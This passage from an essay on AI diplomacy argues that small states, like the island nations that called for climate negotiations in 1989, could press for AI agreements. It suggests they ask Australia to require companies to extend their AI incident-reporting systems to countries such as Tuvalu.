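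The pessimist can reply that the islands could at least withhold their consent to a climate treaty, whereas small states have no AI treaty to refuse. This objection is stronger than the one about material assets, but it describes current diplomacy, which small states can help change. The islands called for climate negotiations in 1989, and they did not need chips or cobalt to do so.

Small states would still need a powerful country to want an agreement, and the United States does not. Australia now wants fast notification of AI incidents for its own reasons, and its market is big enough to let it demand this. Its proposed law would protect only Australia, but a company that has built a reporting system for one government can extend it to Tuvalu for almost nothing. Small states could ask Australia to require companies to do so.
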